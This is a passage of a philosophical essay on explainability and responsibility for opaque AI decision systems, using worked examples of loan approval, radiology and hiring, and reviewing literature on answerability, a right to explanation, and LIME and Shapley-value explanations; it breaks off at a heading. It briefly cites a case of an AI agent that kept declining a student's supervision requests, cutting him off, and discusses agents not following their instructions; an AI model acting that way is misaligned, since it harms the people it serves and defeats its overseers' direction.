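Suppose a loan officer judges whether applicants will repay. She is right 80 per cent of the time, and a system whose workings she cannot follow is right 90 per cent of the time. Their errors are independent, meaning that the system is equally likely to be wrong about an applicant whether she is right or wrong. The system alone is right in 18 per cent of cases (0.2 × 0.9) and she alone is right in 8 per cent (0.8 × 0.1), so they disagree in 26 per cent. When they disagree, the system is right about 69 per cent of the time (0.18/0.26).

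Now suppose the system is only 60 per cent accurate for applicants from one group, while her accuracy is unchanged. When the two disagree about an applicant from this group, the probability that the system is right falls to 0.12/0.44, or about 27 per cent.

| Who is right | System 90% accurate | System 60% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 72% | 48% |
| Only the system | 18% | 12% |
| Only the loan officer | 8% | 32% |
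| Neither | 2% | 8% |

The officer needs no explanation to work this out. If she has to settle all disagreements within a group the same way, she does best to side with the system for most applicants and with herself for this group. If she knows the figure of 60 per cent and defers to the system anyway, she can tell that she is probably making a mistake, so she could be responsible for wrongly refusing someone a loan. Baum and colleagues argued that a manager who disagrees with an unexplained recommendation often has to choose arbitrarily, though they made an exception for cases that a known track record can settle. Judging by this calculation, the exception could cover many cases.

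However, she cannot tell from the figures which disagreements the system has got right. If she always follows it for ordinary applicants, then in every 100 she will misjudge 8 whom she would have judged correctly by herself. At best, explaining disagreements would let her identify all these cases without error and raise her accuracy from 90 to 98 per cent. She would still misjudge the 2 per cent that both she and the system get wrong. A realistic explanation would achieve less, and a misleading one could make her decisions worse.

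She also needs to know more than the two accuracy figures. Suppose 80 per cent of applicants would repay, and that she and the system are each as accurate for applicants who would repay as for those who would default. When she predicts repayment and the system predicts default, the system is right only 36 per cent of the time, even though it is more accurate overall. When their predictions are reversed, the system is right 90 per cent of the time.

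The errors are also unlikely to be fully independent, since a system that learned from loan officers' past decisions may repeat their mistakes. In the extreme case, the system is wrong only about applicants whom she also misjudges. The system is then right whenever they disagree, but their agreement is less reassuring, because it is correct 89 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent if their errors were independent.

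### Accuracy for the right person at the right time

An overall score can hide a serious weakness. If the group in the example makes up 5 per cent of applicants, the system can judge 60 per cent of them and about 92 per cent of everyone else correctly, and still score 90 per cent overall. An officer who knew only the overall score would defer to the system even on this group, which she judges more accurately than it does.

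The bank could publish separate accuracy figures for each group, but every applicant belongs to many groups. A self-employed woman of 60 from a small town might be in one group that the system judges well and another that it judges badly. The more narrowly the bank defines her group, the fewer past cases it has to go on. If it had records of only ten similar applicants, and the system was right about six of them, a 95 per cent confidence interval for its accuracy would run from about 31 to 83 per cent. The officer could not tell from this whether to trust the system over her own judgement. If an explanation gave self-employment as the main reason for the low rating, the officer would at least know which accuracy figure to ask for.

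Accuracy figures also go out of date. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, imagine a diagnostic system that correctly gives weight to a zip code because a toxic factory there causes severe cancers. The factory closes, but the system still treats the zip code as a sign of severe disease, and some patients have surgery for tumours that would never have harmed them. Such mistakes are hard to notice because a patient who is well after an unnecessary operation looks like a success. Véliz and colleagues think that only randomised trials would reveal them. Durán and Jongsma acknowledge that reliability can also vary by location, and mention that the cancer system Watson for Oncology was not equally reliable in New York and Copenhagen.

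Regular local testing would deal with much of this, but some recommendations depend on values as well as facts. Véliz and colleagues give the example of a system that recommends a course of chemotherapy. The recommendation may depend on a judgement about how much pain a longer life is worth, and if the system is opaque, neither doctor nor patient can find out what it was. A high accuracy score would not help them, because someone had to make a similar judgement to decide which recommendations counted as correct.

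Buijsman objects for a different reason: a system's accuracy is not the same as the accuracy of the decisions people make with it. In an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, people tried to spot deceptive hotel reviews with help from a system that was right 86 per cent of the time. They were right 55.5 per cent of the time without help and 53.9 per cent with it. When they disagreed with the system, they kept their own answer 72 per cent of the time. If the system's errors were independent of theirs, the system would have been right in about 83 per cent of disagreements.

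People can also trust a system too much. Dell'Acqua asked 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 job candidates. Those with an 85 per cent accurate system spent less time on the task and did worse than those with a 75 per cent accurate one.

Neither experiment shows that explanations would have helped. Buijsman also accepts that if an opaque system leads to better final decisions, nobody can object to it on the basis of outcomes. But anyone who approves a system because of its accuracy should test it together with the people who will use it.

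### Robbins on which decisions need explaining

Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, argues that the demand for explanation applies to decisions, not to the people or systems that make them. When Robbins's daughter hits her brother, she owes an explanation, but when she suddenly starts dancing, "I don't know" is an acceptable answer. The fact that she must explain the hitting doesn't mean that children in general should be explainable. Similarly, a system that blocks a credit card until the customer confirms a purchase only has to work well, but refusing someone a loan requires reasons, whether a clerk or a computer does it.

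Some of the systems that Robbins considers harmless are less clearly so, such as one that listens to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. It is 93 per cent accurate, compared with 73 per cent for human operators, and about 30 seconds faster. Robbins says it cannot cause harm, because a patient whose cardiac arrest it misses is no worse off than without it. That assumes operators will listen as carefully as before, and Dell'Acqua's findings about recruiters give some reason to doubt that they will. The case for the system may still be excellent, but it depends on how many lives the system saves.

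Robbins argues that when a decision needs explaining, an explanation helps someone overrule a bad output only if they already know which considerations are acceptable. A loan officer who learns that the system counted debts against an applicant has to know whether debts of that size are a good reason to refuse the loan. But if the bank knows which considerations are acceptable, it could write them into an ordinary program with readable rules and would not need machine learning. Robbins concludes that machine learning should not be used to make decisions that require an explanation.

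People can recognise a bad reason without being able to list all the good ones or say how much each should count, so this argument is too hasty. The officer may know that she must ignore race and can consider debt, but not know how much weight to give the debts of someone with two part-time jobs. Machine learning could estimate that weight, and an explanation could help her notice a forbidden factor. The argument is stronger for systems that combine thousands of small factors, because she may be unable to say which are acceptable.

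Robbins also gives an example against relying on accuracy alone. A system labels someone a dangerous criminal because of their race, and the person turns out to be dangerous. An accuracy test would count this as a success, but the label was still unjustified. Krishnan, a critic of explainability whom Buijsman discusses, replies that developers can detect and correct bias by comparing outcomes across groups. That comparison might reveal that a system treats one race unfairly in general, but not whether race decided this person's case.

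In the 2025 paper on when explanations are useful, Robbins goes further and argues that post-hoc explanations of opaque systems have no ethical value. When a system classifies a mole as cancerous, a biopsy can show whether it is right, so nobody has an ethical need for an explanation. No such check can show that a company hired the best candidate, because even if the person hired does well, the company may have turned away someone better. People therefore need to assess the considerations behind the choice. Robbins compares a post-hoc explanation to asking an outside committee to guess why a hiring committee chose someone, without speaking to its members. Such guesses may still be useful to researchers, who could test whether an unexpected feature of moles is a sign of cancer.

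The mole example works only for positive results. If the system classifies the mole as benign, the doctor will probably not order a biopsy, and nobody will discover a mistake until much later. The more doctors trust a system, the fewer of its outputs they are likely to check.

The point about hiring is also awkward for defenders of reliability. If nobody can establish who the best candidate was, nobody can show that the software picks that person 90 per cent of the time. The company that rejected April therefore cannot produce the kind of figure the loan officer had. It could measure something narrower, such as whether the people it hires stay for two years, but it would then have to defend that as a measure of a good manager.

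### A double standard for machines and people

Defenders of opaque systems often reply that nobody demands such full explanations from human beings. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, review evidence that much human decision-making is far from transparent. They worry that people hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard, possibly because they overestimate how transparent humans can be.

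Hill's *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics* breaks the reasoning into two premises: that opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as human decision-makers, and that, if so, it is a mistake to be concerned that these systems should be more transparent. The second premise is doubtful. If two hospitals are equally dirty, patients can reasonably want both to be cleaner. The comparison with humans is more useful to someone who has to choose between a person and a system today, because if the two are equally opaque, opacity is no reason to choose the person.

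Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, defend a double standard and specify two kinds of situation in which algorithms should be more transparent than people. Several differences could justify holding algorithms to a higher standard. One is that people can choose how an algorithm works. Véliz and colleagues point out that aspirin works the same way year after year and that its mechanism is a natural fact, whereas many algorithms change as they receive new data and all of them work as they do because of human choices. A developer may therefore be able to choose a simpler model. Algorithms can also do harm on a larger scale. A prejudiced manager harms applicants to one company, while a flaw in popular hiring software can harm the same applicant at every company that uses it.

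People's explanations of their own decisions can be useful even when they are not very accurate. Buijsman argues that others can judge the reasons a person gives, and that people would probably not bother to give reasons if doing so did not improve decisions. A manager who says she rejected an applicant for lack of experience can expect a colleague to ask why she hired someone with less. If she has no good answer, she may have to reconsider, even if lack of experience was never her real reason.

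Systems are much easier to test than people. A bank can run the same application through its software a thousand times, changing only the applicant's name, but a loan officer would soon notice the repetition. London counts this as an advantage of computers over doctors. It may be reasonable to ask more of machines than of people, but that could mean requiring more testing instead of an explanation.

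### Choosing to use a system nobody can explain

If passing tests is what justifies using an opaque system, much of the responsibility falls on those who decide that it has passed. Calderonio (2025), in *The Start Button Problem*, imagines an automated car factory where a person only presses a button to start each production run. If the run goes as planned, that person is responsible for the car. But if a part is missing, the robots may improvise a substitute, and the car then differs from its design. The robots are not responsible for any resulting harm, and Calderonio thinks it may be too much to hold the person fully responsible, because that person could not foresee or control what the robots did.

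Responsibility depends largely on what the person could foresee. If earlier runs had shown that the robots improvise in one car out of 200, whoever pressed the button would have accepted that risk without knowing which car it would affect. An organisation that deploys a well-tested system is usually in this position, and so is a commander who knows a weapon's error rate but not when it will next go wrong.

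People can be to blame for harm that results from a risk they knowingly took. A drunk driver who kills a pedestrian is to blame for the death, even though he did not know whom he would hit. A careful, sober driver also imposes a small risk on others, but is not to blame if he hits a child who suddenly runs into the road, because that risk was justified.

The risk of using a more accurate system will often be justified, but some people will still be worse off. Suppose a hospital's doctors misread 5 per cent of scans and a new system misreads 2.5 per cent. For 10,000 patients, the system reduces mistakes from 500 to 250. But if the errors are independent, the doctors would have correctly read about 238 of the 250 scans that the system misreads. The hospital can know in advance that some patients will be worse off in this way, but not which ones.

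Lang and colleagues describe a case of this kind. A radiologist suspects that a tumour is malignant, but a system that is more accurate than he is rates it as benign with high confidence. He defers to the system, perhaps because he has disagreed with it before and been wrong, and does not recommend a biopsy. The tumour is malignant, and the patient dies. Without the system, he would have trusted his own judgement.

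Bjerring and Busch (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and Patient-Centered Decision-Making*, argue that if AI systems become more accurate and knowledgeable than doctors, doctors will have at least a presumptive duty to align their verdicts with those of the systems. On that view, blaming the radiologist would mean blaming him for doing his duty. Lang and colleagues also doubt that he neglected a duty, since he had no way to find the source of the disagreement. They expect asking another doctor to become less useful as systems improve.

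This seems too generous to the radiologist, because he could have recommended a biopsy. Suppose the accuracy figures were the same as in the loan example, and malignant and benign tumours were equally common among such patients. There would be a 31 per cent chance that he was right about the cancer, which is surely enough to justify a biopsy. He could have accepted that the system was probably right and still recommended a biopsy, just as two doctors can believe the same sepsis warning and act differently. With a nearly perfect system, the chance of cancer might be too small to justify one, and he would have a much better excuse.

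The hospital may be at fault as well. Lang and colleagues hold it responsible for choosing to rely on diagnoses whose basis nobody can see. It is easier to defend the narrower charge that a hospital is culpably ignorant if it fails to run tests it could and should have run, such as checking how accurate the system is for different groups of its own patients. The system's opacity does not excuse this failure, because the tests do not require anyone to see inside it.

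Lang and colleagues discuss Ezio Di Nucci's view that people who delegate a task to a system remain as responsible for the outcome as if they had done it themselves. On this view, if a hospital uses a computer to allocate scarce treatment by lottery, the staff are as responsible for the result as if they had thrown darts at a board. Lang and colleagues reply that the radiologist combined the system's judgement with his own rather than handing over a decision he had already made. Review boards and committees often take part in high-risk decisions too, and the developers have contributed as well. Many people helped to cause the death, but that does not show that any of them was to blame for it.

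### Taking responsibility without being to blame

Lang and colleagues propose that the people involved should voluntarily share the responsibility that the system leaves unassigned. Doctors and hospitals would take responsibility for explaining diagnoses to patients and making up for harm after a mistake, and developers for anticipating mistakes and preventing repeats. A radiologist might say that he relied on technology that rarely makes mistakes, that his advice caused grave harm and that he is sorry. The hospital might help with the costs even if it did not regard the mistake as malpractice.

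They call this forced supererogation, a term from the philosopher Shlomo Cohen. Normally, someone who declines to do more than duty requires does nothing wrong. They argue that in this case taking responsibility is praiseworthy and refusing is wrong, but that nobody is to blame for refusing. They think refusing is wrong partly because everyone involved chose to build or use the system knowing that it would sometimes fail inexplicably. They also fear that developers and hospitals that refuse will become careless.

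For these reasons, refusing seems blameworthy. If a hospital knowingly exposes patients to a risk and then turns away those who are harmed, people can reasonably blame it for the refusal, even if they cannot blame it for the mistaken diagnosis.

Taking responsibility also has limits. Lang and colleagues accept that nobody can have a duty to do the impossible, and they think these systems may be too opaque for anyone to explain their diagnoses. If so, a doctor who takes responsibility for explaining a diagnosis still cannot explain it, though she can tell the patient why the hospital uses the system and how accurate it is for similar people. Buddeberg thinks that when nobody understands how a system reached its conclusion, a human intermediary can at best explain the intentions behind its use or how others used it.

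Developers may find it easier to correct mistakes, because they can sometimes identify the cause without a full explanation. Buijsman gives the example of Tesla's driving software, which mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light, presumably because of its shape and colour. Subtler mistakes are harder to diagnose, and even when developers understand one, they often have few ways to fix it besides training the system on more or different data.

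The proposal could give the patient's family an apology, compensation and some assurance that the developers will try to prevent similar deaths. It does not give them anyone to blame for the mistaken diagnosis, since Lang and colleagues say that the people who take responsibility are not blameworthy. A doctor does not become blameworthy by saying "it was my fault" to settle a dispute.

Whether anyone is to blame for a particular wrong depends largely on how the system came into use. If the bank's managers knew that the system was right about only 60 per cent of the people in one group and told officers to follow it anyway, they are as much to blame for the wrongful refusals as executives who knowingly buy biased hiring software are for the discrimination it causes. If they never asked for the figure, they may be to blame for that. But if they tested the system carefully, found no such problem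 and kept checking, perhaps nobody is to blame when it makes a mistake.

Tested reliability may be an acceptable substitute for an explanation when the mistake is a misdiagnosis or a wrong prediction about whether someone will repay a loan, because careful people make these mistakes too. It is harder to accept when an applicant's race influenced the decision. Tests may show that the system is as accurate for her racial group as for everyone else without showing that it treated her fairly.

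## Answering to the people affected by a decision

Suppose a bank's software turns down Steve's application for a loan. The bank has tested the software and knows that it is right about nine applicants in ten. That may be enough to clear the loan officer of blame if the software is wrong about Steve, but Steve still does not know why the bank refused him. Some philosophers think the better argument for explainability starts from answerability, the duty to give reasons to people like Steve, rather than from blame.

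### Responsible to whom?

*Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability* (Coeckelbergh, 2019) assumes that only humans can be responsible, because AI systems lack freedom and consciousness. It also relies on the epistemic condition, which Coeckelbergh traces to Aristotle. Aristotle's list of the ways people can be ignorant includes ignorance of the instrument they are using. A judge who keeps someone in prison longer because of a risk score, without knowing how the software arrived at it, is ignorant in this way.

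Requiring this much knowledge seems too strict, since a doctor who prescribes lithium knows well enough what she is doing. But the distinctive part of the argument does not depend on that requirement. Coeckelbergh points out that responsibility involves a second party, the "responsibility patient", who is affected by the action and can rightly ask for reasons. (Someone else can ask on behalf of a person who is unable to.) Even if the judge knows that the score is reliable, the prisoner can ask her why he has to stay in prison, and she has not answered him if all she can say is that the score was high.

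Coeckelbergh concludes that a judge who uses software owes the explanation herself, and that the software only has to be transparent enough for her to give it. This may not require much transparency, because people rarely give each other the complete causal history of a decision. They pick out what the other person wants to know, and Coeckelbergh suggests asking those affected what kind of explanation they need. The judge must also be willing and able to answer. When machines act too fast for anyone to intervene, as in missile defence or high-frequency trading, Coeckelbergh says the question "Why?" always comes too late, and that society should consider whether to allow so much automation. Although it is then too late to change the outcome, an officer who switched on a missile-defence system can still explain that decision to a bereaved family.

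Coeckelbergh also asks whether people need explanations or reasons, then treats the two much the same, although they can differ in a case like Steve's.

### One refused loan and two kinds of answer

In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) describe Steve, who is refused a loan, and a tool that might show him he would have got it if his income had been a certain percentage higher. They doubt that such tools show what happened inside the system. But suppose the bank can give Steve a perfectly accurate list of what influenced the refusal: he has moved house three times in four years, applied at two in the morning and has large debts. He wouldn't know from this whether any of these was a good reason to refuse him. He might ask what the time of night has to do with repaying a loan. If the bank replies that people who apply at night default more often, it still has to explain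 why it is fair to hold that against him.

Now suppose the loan officer goes through Steve's finances without the software. Steve takes home £2,000 a month, and pays £900 in rent and £500 towards existing debts. The new loan would cost him £450 a month, leaving £150 for everything else. The bank does not lend to people who would be left with less than £300, because most of them would have to miss payments or go without essentials. This is a good reason to refuse, and Steve can check every figure. The officer can give this reason without knowing anything about how the software works.

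Babic and colleagues think justifications of this kind matter more than explanations. They argue that people can trust a reliable system whose use is justifiable even if nobody can explain its outputs. They compare this to an American appeals court, which looks for legal errors and asks whether the trial judge's stated reasons are sound, but does not investigate the judge's true motives. They also note that if a system predicts that a patient will die within a year, explaining the prediction to her does not settle whether her doctor should have told her about it. In *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, Kolářová and Schmude (2026) similarly argue that people who want to contest a decision need to know its rationale and not just how the system works.

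However, a sound justification can be a pretext. If the bank has lent to 40 other people who were left with £150 a month, its rule is not why it refused Steve, and he has a legitimate complaint even though the rule is reasonable. The bank could find this out by comparing its decisions, without looking inside the software.

Such comparisons are likely to reveal only what somebody thinks to look for. Babic and colleagues imagine a simple, transparent system for allocating organs that uses all the right factors but also cuts a patient's chance of a fair allocation by a tenth if they drive a red sports car. They use the example to show that understanding a system can reduce trust in it, but it also shows why understanding is useful. Anyone who read the rules would find the flaw at once. If the hospital only had to justify each allocation, it could cite the legitimate factors for years, and an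 auditor would be unlikely to check what cars the patients drove. Steve mainly needs a justification, but he may sometimes need an accurate causal account to find out whether the justification is honest.

### The argument for a right to explanation

Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, argues that people have a moral right to explanations, as distinct from the legal rights in Europe and in American credit law that *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes. The argument has five premises:

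1. People have a right to something if it is necessary to protect an important and widespread interest from a threat, and if nobody could reasonably reject the cost.
2. People have an interest in "informed self-advocacy", which means being able to influence the rules they live under, plan around them and get mistakes corrected.
3. This interest is especially important in institutions that have power over people who cannot realistically avoid them.
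4. Opaque decisions threaten it.
5. Explanations are necessary to protect it, and their cost is tolerable.

The third premise covers courts, welfare offices, and private companies that control things people can hardly do without. As an example of the fourth, Washington, D.C., introduced a complex, proprietary model in 2009 to help decide which teachers to fire. Teachers who lost their jobs could not find anyone to tell them why.

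The fifth premise is the most controversial. In 2012 and 2013 Kyle Behm, who had been diagnosed with bipolar disorder, applied for several low-skilled jobs and got none. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest rating, on a personality test. Kyle never received an explanation, but his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint. Vredenburgh argues that this does not show that evidence alone is enough to object, because most people in Kyle's position do not have a lawyer for a father. A woman who learns that an employer rejected her because of her credit score probably does not know that the employer treats the score as a sign of trustworthiness, or that it is a doubtful sign. To object, she needs to know why the employer uses it.

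A person affected by a decision may also need help, and Vredenburgh thinks institutions should provide free experts and advocates. When Indiana automated its welfare system, people received notices saying they had failed to cooperate. Previously they could have called a caseworker, who would have told them which signature or document was missing.

To limit the burden of explaining decisions, Vredenburgh restricts what an explanation must contain. It should give the general rule behind the decision and the main reasons for that rule. People who want to plan also need to know what generally leads to a good outcome, such as what helps borrowers repay. They usually do not need the causal history of their own case. For example, the Australian government used an algorithm that looked for overpaid benefits by spreading each person's annual income evenly over the year. Someone who earned 26,000 dollars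 in six months and nothing in the other six would appear to have earned 1,000 dollars every fortnight, and might get a debt notice for benefits they were entitled to. Once people knew the method, they could challenge the notices without knowing more about how the algorithm had handled their own case.

That algorithm was simple. For a complex system, Vredenburgh suggests using a simpler set of rules that gives similar results. Suppose the simpler rules match the bank's software for 95 per cent of applicants. Out of 10,000 people, 500 will get a decision that differs from the one the rules predict. Steve might spend a year paying off his debts to meet the rules, and still be refused because he is one of the 500. The bank could avoid this by following the published rules whenever they conflict with the software, but then it might as well use the rules alone.

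Vredenburgh accepts that explanations of some systems will be somewhat inaccurate, and allows more abstract ones when an institution is distributing benefits. But when an institution imposes serious harms or withholds entitlements, the right to explanation rules out opaque procedures that give people no chance to learn how to comply. Strictness seems justified here because people usually can't apply to another welfare office, as they could to another bank.

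In *Why a Right to an Explanation of Algorithmic Decision-Making Should Exist*, Kim and Routledge defend the right on the basis of trust. They argue that informed consent does not end once someone has handed over their data. Their argument applies most naturally to people who gave their data voluntarily, whereas Vredenburgh's also covers people who had no choice.

### The case against the right

Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) argue in *No right to an explanation* that people have no right to an explanation in most cases and for most kinds of explanation. They consider three versions of the right: a right to an explanation of a particular bureaucratic decision, a right based on the idea that public power must be justifiable to the citizens subject to it, and a right to a general explanation of a whole system. They conclude that these rights are superfluous, impossible to satisfy, or not the best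 way to get what people want from them.

Each of these objections might apply to Steve. If his finances already justify the refusal, explaining the software adds little. If the software combines thousands of small factors, perhaps nobody can explain it to him in a useful way. And if he suspects discrimination, he would probably learn more from an audit of all the bank's decisions than from his own file.

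Karlan and Kugelberg also object that defenders of the right to an explanation demand more justification for certain automated decisions than for similar policies based on social or natural science. This objection has less force against Vredenburgh, whose argument applies to any powerful institution that people cannot avoid. One of Vredenburgh's main examples is the court in Kafka's *The Trial*, which is completely opaque and uses no computers.

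They concede that sometimes only an explanation would reveal that a decision was unjustified, but they think such cases are too rare and scattered to support a right to one. Their rarity does not seem enough to rule out a right. Even if most defendants are guilty, every defendant has a right to hear the evidence, because nobody can tell in advance which of them are innocent. Steve likewise cannot tell whether his case is one of the rare ones until he has an explanation. But this argument works only if the explanation is likely to expose a mistake and is not too burdensome to provide. An explanation of a single output from an opaque system may meet neither condition. Stating the bank's lending rule and the reason for it is usually much easier.

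*Enslaving the Algorithm* (2018) raises more practical objections. A right to explanation leaves it to individuals to challenge bad decisions, and very few people use their existing right to request their own data. Even if they get an explanation, it may not show that the system is unfair, and it will often come too late to help them. *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* argues that the explanations people have moral reasons to want are difficult or impossible to extract from automated systems, and recommends judging those systems by their outcomes instead.

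Vredenburgh's free experts would answer some of these objections, since an adviser who sees hundreds of refusals can notice a pattern that no single applicant could. Judging outcomes is also a good way to check whether the bank treats groups fairly, but it would not tell Steve what he could do to get a loan next year, or let him point out that the bank has the wrong figure for his rent.

### Answering for what nobody foresaw

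Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, argues for strict moral answerability, the view that people can owe an answer for a harm they neither foresaw nor controlled. Kiener starts with Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. It would be callous of the driver to say that this was bad luck and had nothing to do with him. Kiener thinks the parents can demand an answer because the driver contributed to the harm and had an obligation to guard against it, and that these two conditions are enough to make someone answerable.

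Kiener supports this with an idea from the legal philosopher John Gardner. If a father has a reason to take his children to the beach today but doesn't, it becomes a reason to do the next best thing, such as taking them tomorrow or at least apologising. Similarly, the driver can no longer protect the child, but he can explain himself to the parents and assure them that he took care. The philosopher David Shoemaker denies that the driver is answerable, because the accident does not reflect his judgement. Whether or not this makes him answerable, the driver seems to owe the parents something that a passer-by does not.

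Applied to AI, this makes many people answerable. In one of Kiener's examples, Carol designs software that makes a car speed up when the road looks clear, but it occasionally mistakes a gap in the fog for a clear road. Dan, the owner, has fitted tyres that save fuel but grip badly in the wet. One foggy day the car speeds up, skids and crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres alone would have caused the crash, but Carol and Dan are each answerable for all of it, and so are any testers, regulators and designers who contributed. Kiener concludes that AI creates an abundance of responsibility rather than a gap. This raises a new problem, because holding everyone answerable is impractical and singling out a few is arbitrary. The problem may be less serious than it sounds, because Kiener allows that it can be appropriate to approach those who are more responsible first.

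Kiener says that answerability is not the same as explainability. If everyone knows the lorry driver was not at fault, the driver can say little more than that he did his best and failed. Carol and Dan are answerable in the same way, even if nobody can explain why the software misread the fog. If Kiener is right, neither the strong claim nor the operator claim is true of answerability.

But the family of someone killed in the crash still needs to know whom to ask. In another of Kiener's examples, a glitch in Dan's settings makes the car accelerate, and a fault in Carol's backup system would have done the same if the settings had not. Only Dan is answerable, because Carol's system played no part in what happened. The two faults might look the same to an onlooker, so someone has to reconstruct what happened inside the car. Good logs might be enough. Carol's answer in the fog case also depends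 on what investigators find. She can describe how she tested the software, but if nobody knows why it failed, neither she nor the family can tell whether a better test would have prevented the crash.

Kiener's account also fits accidents better than decisions. A crash is obviously a harm, but refusing a loan breaches a bank's obligations only if the refusal is wrongful. Steve may need the reasons for a refusal just to find out whether there is a wrong to answer for.

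### Giving reasons in advance

In September 2026 Baum and colleagues proposed a way to make people answerable for what AI agents do. In their case of the agent that cut a student off from supervision, the head of the research group should write a "normative agenda" setting out the agent's purpose, what it may do, which considerations matter and when it should hand a decision back to her. She should then review what the agent does and revise the agenda.

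The agenda must be expressible as reasons. A fixed list of rules is not enough, because reasons have exceptions that nobody can list in full. For instance, the agent may normally decline unsolicited media requests, but perhaps not one from a journalist who is a long-standing collaborator. A target to maximise is not enough either if it hides the considerations behind it.

The person directing the machine must therefore have reasons to give, not just the machine. If the student asks why the agent kept declining his requests, the head of the group can defend the priorities she set or admit that she should have distinguished supervision from routine meetings. He can dispute her answer without knowing anything about neural networks. A bank's managers could answer Steve similarly if they had told an agent what to look for in a borrower and why.

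However, the instructions justify what the agent did only if it followed them. If she told it to protect time for students and it declined the requests anyway, quoting her instructions does not explain the refusals. Baum and colleagues say the provider must answer when the system fails to follow a reasonable agenda. They therefore also require that people be able to compare the agent's conduct with its instructions. They add that a million machine-readable justifications would be useless if no human could read them. If high-risk systems cannot meet these requirements, people should wait to deploy them. The proposal keeps the demand for explainability but shifts attention from single outputs to patterns in what the agent does.

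It is also designed for one person directing one or more agents. In a bank or an army, one person may write the instructions, another launch the agent, and a third handle complaints. Baum and colleagues leave such cases for later work.

### Apologies, remedies and human review

If people are owed an answer, it need not always be an explanation. Kiener says an acknowledgement or an apology is sometimes enough. That is plausible when the facts are known and nobody was at fault, but less plausible in Steve's case. The bank can say it is sorry that he did not get the loan, but it cannot sincerely apologise for wrongly refusing him unless it has some reason to think the refusal was wrong.

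People affected by a decision need an explanation even if a remedy may matter more to them. Someone whose benefits stopped by mistake probably wants the money more than the reason, but somebody has to discover the mistake before correcting it. If she gets her benefits back without learning why they stopped, she cannot prevent the same thing from happening next month. Compensating everyone who complains would avoid the need to find mistakes, but it would be expensive and would still leave people unable to plan.

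Human review comes closest to meeting the whole claim. If an officer looks at Steve's application afresh, reaches her own decision and tells him why, her reasons are the reasons for the decision that now stands. Steve can dispute them, and nobody has to explain the software. This works only if she can judge the application herself. If she has only the score to go on, or always defers to it, she is just confirming the original refusal.

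Review also helps only those who ask for it. If the bank wrongly refuses 200 people and 10 of them request a review, 190 wrongful refusals will stand even if the reviewer makes no mistakes. In the hiring case, the reviewer might approve April's application without discovering that the software had marked her down for her race, and the software would go on doing the same to others. So the company would also have to compare outcomes across groups or find out what determined the rankings.

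Some decisions leave a reviewer with little to examine. A welfare office might stop someone's payments because software predicts she will commit fraud, although nothing in her file shows any wrongdoing. No officer can check the prediction against her documents, and the software's accuracy for people like her does not show she deserves to lose the money. Even a perfect explanation of the prediction might only confirm that the office had no good reason to stop her payments.

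## Whether post-hoc explanations describe the real decision

An explanation of April's ranking can alert Herbert to discrimination only if it is faithful, and he cannot tell whether it is just by reading it. Even researchers find faithfulness hard to test because, as *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) points out, nobody has the true explanation for comparison.

### Fitting a simple model around one case

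LIME, a method that Marco Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2016, doesn't need access to the inside of the software. To explain April's score, it makes thousands of altered copies of her application, changing details such as her university or the length of her work history. It runs every copy through the software and records the scores. It then fits a simple formula to them, usually a weighted sum of a few features, and gives the most influence to the copies most like the original. The weights in the formula are the explanation. If "career break" has a weight of −12, Herbert will think that April's career break lowered her score by 12 points.

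A surrogate, a second model used to explain the software's scores, can match those scores while relying on different facts. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives an example from criminal justice. Software that predicts arrests may use age and criminal history but not race. Because both correlate with race in the data, a surrogate that uses race could still match most of the software's predictions, and would wrongly suggest that it predicts someone's arrest because they are Black. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake when it fitted its own model to COMPAS, a commercial risk score that American courts use. Conversely, a surrogate that leaves out race could match software that uses it, and would wrongly suggest that the software ignores race.

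Rudin also argues that any explanation of a black box must be wrong somewhere, because a perfect one would be identical to the model, making the black box unnecessary. This argument is weaker than it seems, because an explanation could leave out most of a calculation and still identify the facts that mattered. But Herbert cannot tell whether the explanation left out something trivial or April's race.

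### Dividing a score between features

Another popular method uses Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing a team's winnings among its players. Here the players are the features of an application. If there are *n* features, the share of feature *i* is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

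*N* is the set of all features, and *S* is any group of them that leaves out *i*. The term *v*(*S*) is the average score when the method fixes only the features in *S* and fills in the rest from other applicants. The term in square brackets is the change in that score when feature *i* joins the group. The fraction weights these changes so that every order of adding the features counts equally.

Suppose a company's software uses only an applicant's degree and postcode, and the average score is 50. One applicant's degree alone gives a score of 60, her postcode alone gives 40, and the two together give 70. There are two orders in which to add them:

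| Order | Change from degree | Change from postcode |
|---|---|---|
| Degree first | +10 (50 to 60) | +10 (60 to 70) |
| Postcode first | +30 (40 to 70) | −10 (50 to 40) |
| Average | +20 | 0 |

The two shares correctly add up to the 20 points by which she beats the average. But the postcode moves her score by ten points in either direction, and its share is 0 only because these two effects cancel out. If applicants need 65 points for an interview, her degree alone would not have been enough. A hiring manager who sees "degree +20, postcode 0" will probably conclude, wrongly, that the software ignored where she lives, and so that he need not worry about the postcode standing in for race.

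A share of zero can hide even larger effects. Suppose half of all applicants have the degree, half live in her postcode area, and the two are unrelated. These scores would produce exactly the figures above:

| | Her postcode area | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Degree | 70 | 50 |
| No degree | 10 | 70 |

The applicant would lose 20 points if she lived elsewhere, while someone from her area without the degree would gain 60 by moving. A manager who saw only her explanation would miss this difference, but an auditor who compared explanations for many applicants would notice it, because the postcode's share is −20 for a local applicant without the degree. The explanation divides up her score correctly, but the manager needs to know what would have happened if she had lived elsewhere.

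### Heatmaps and counterfactuals

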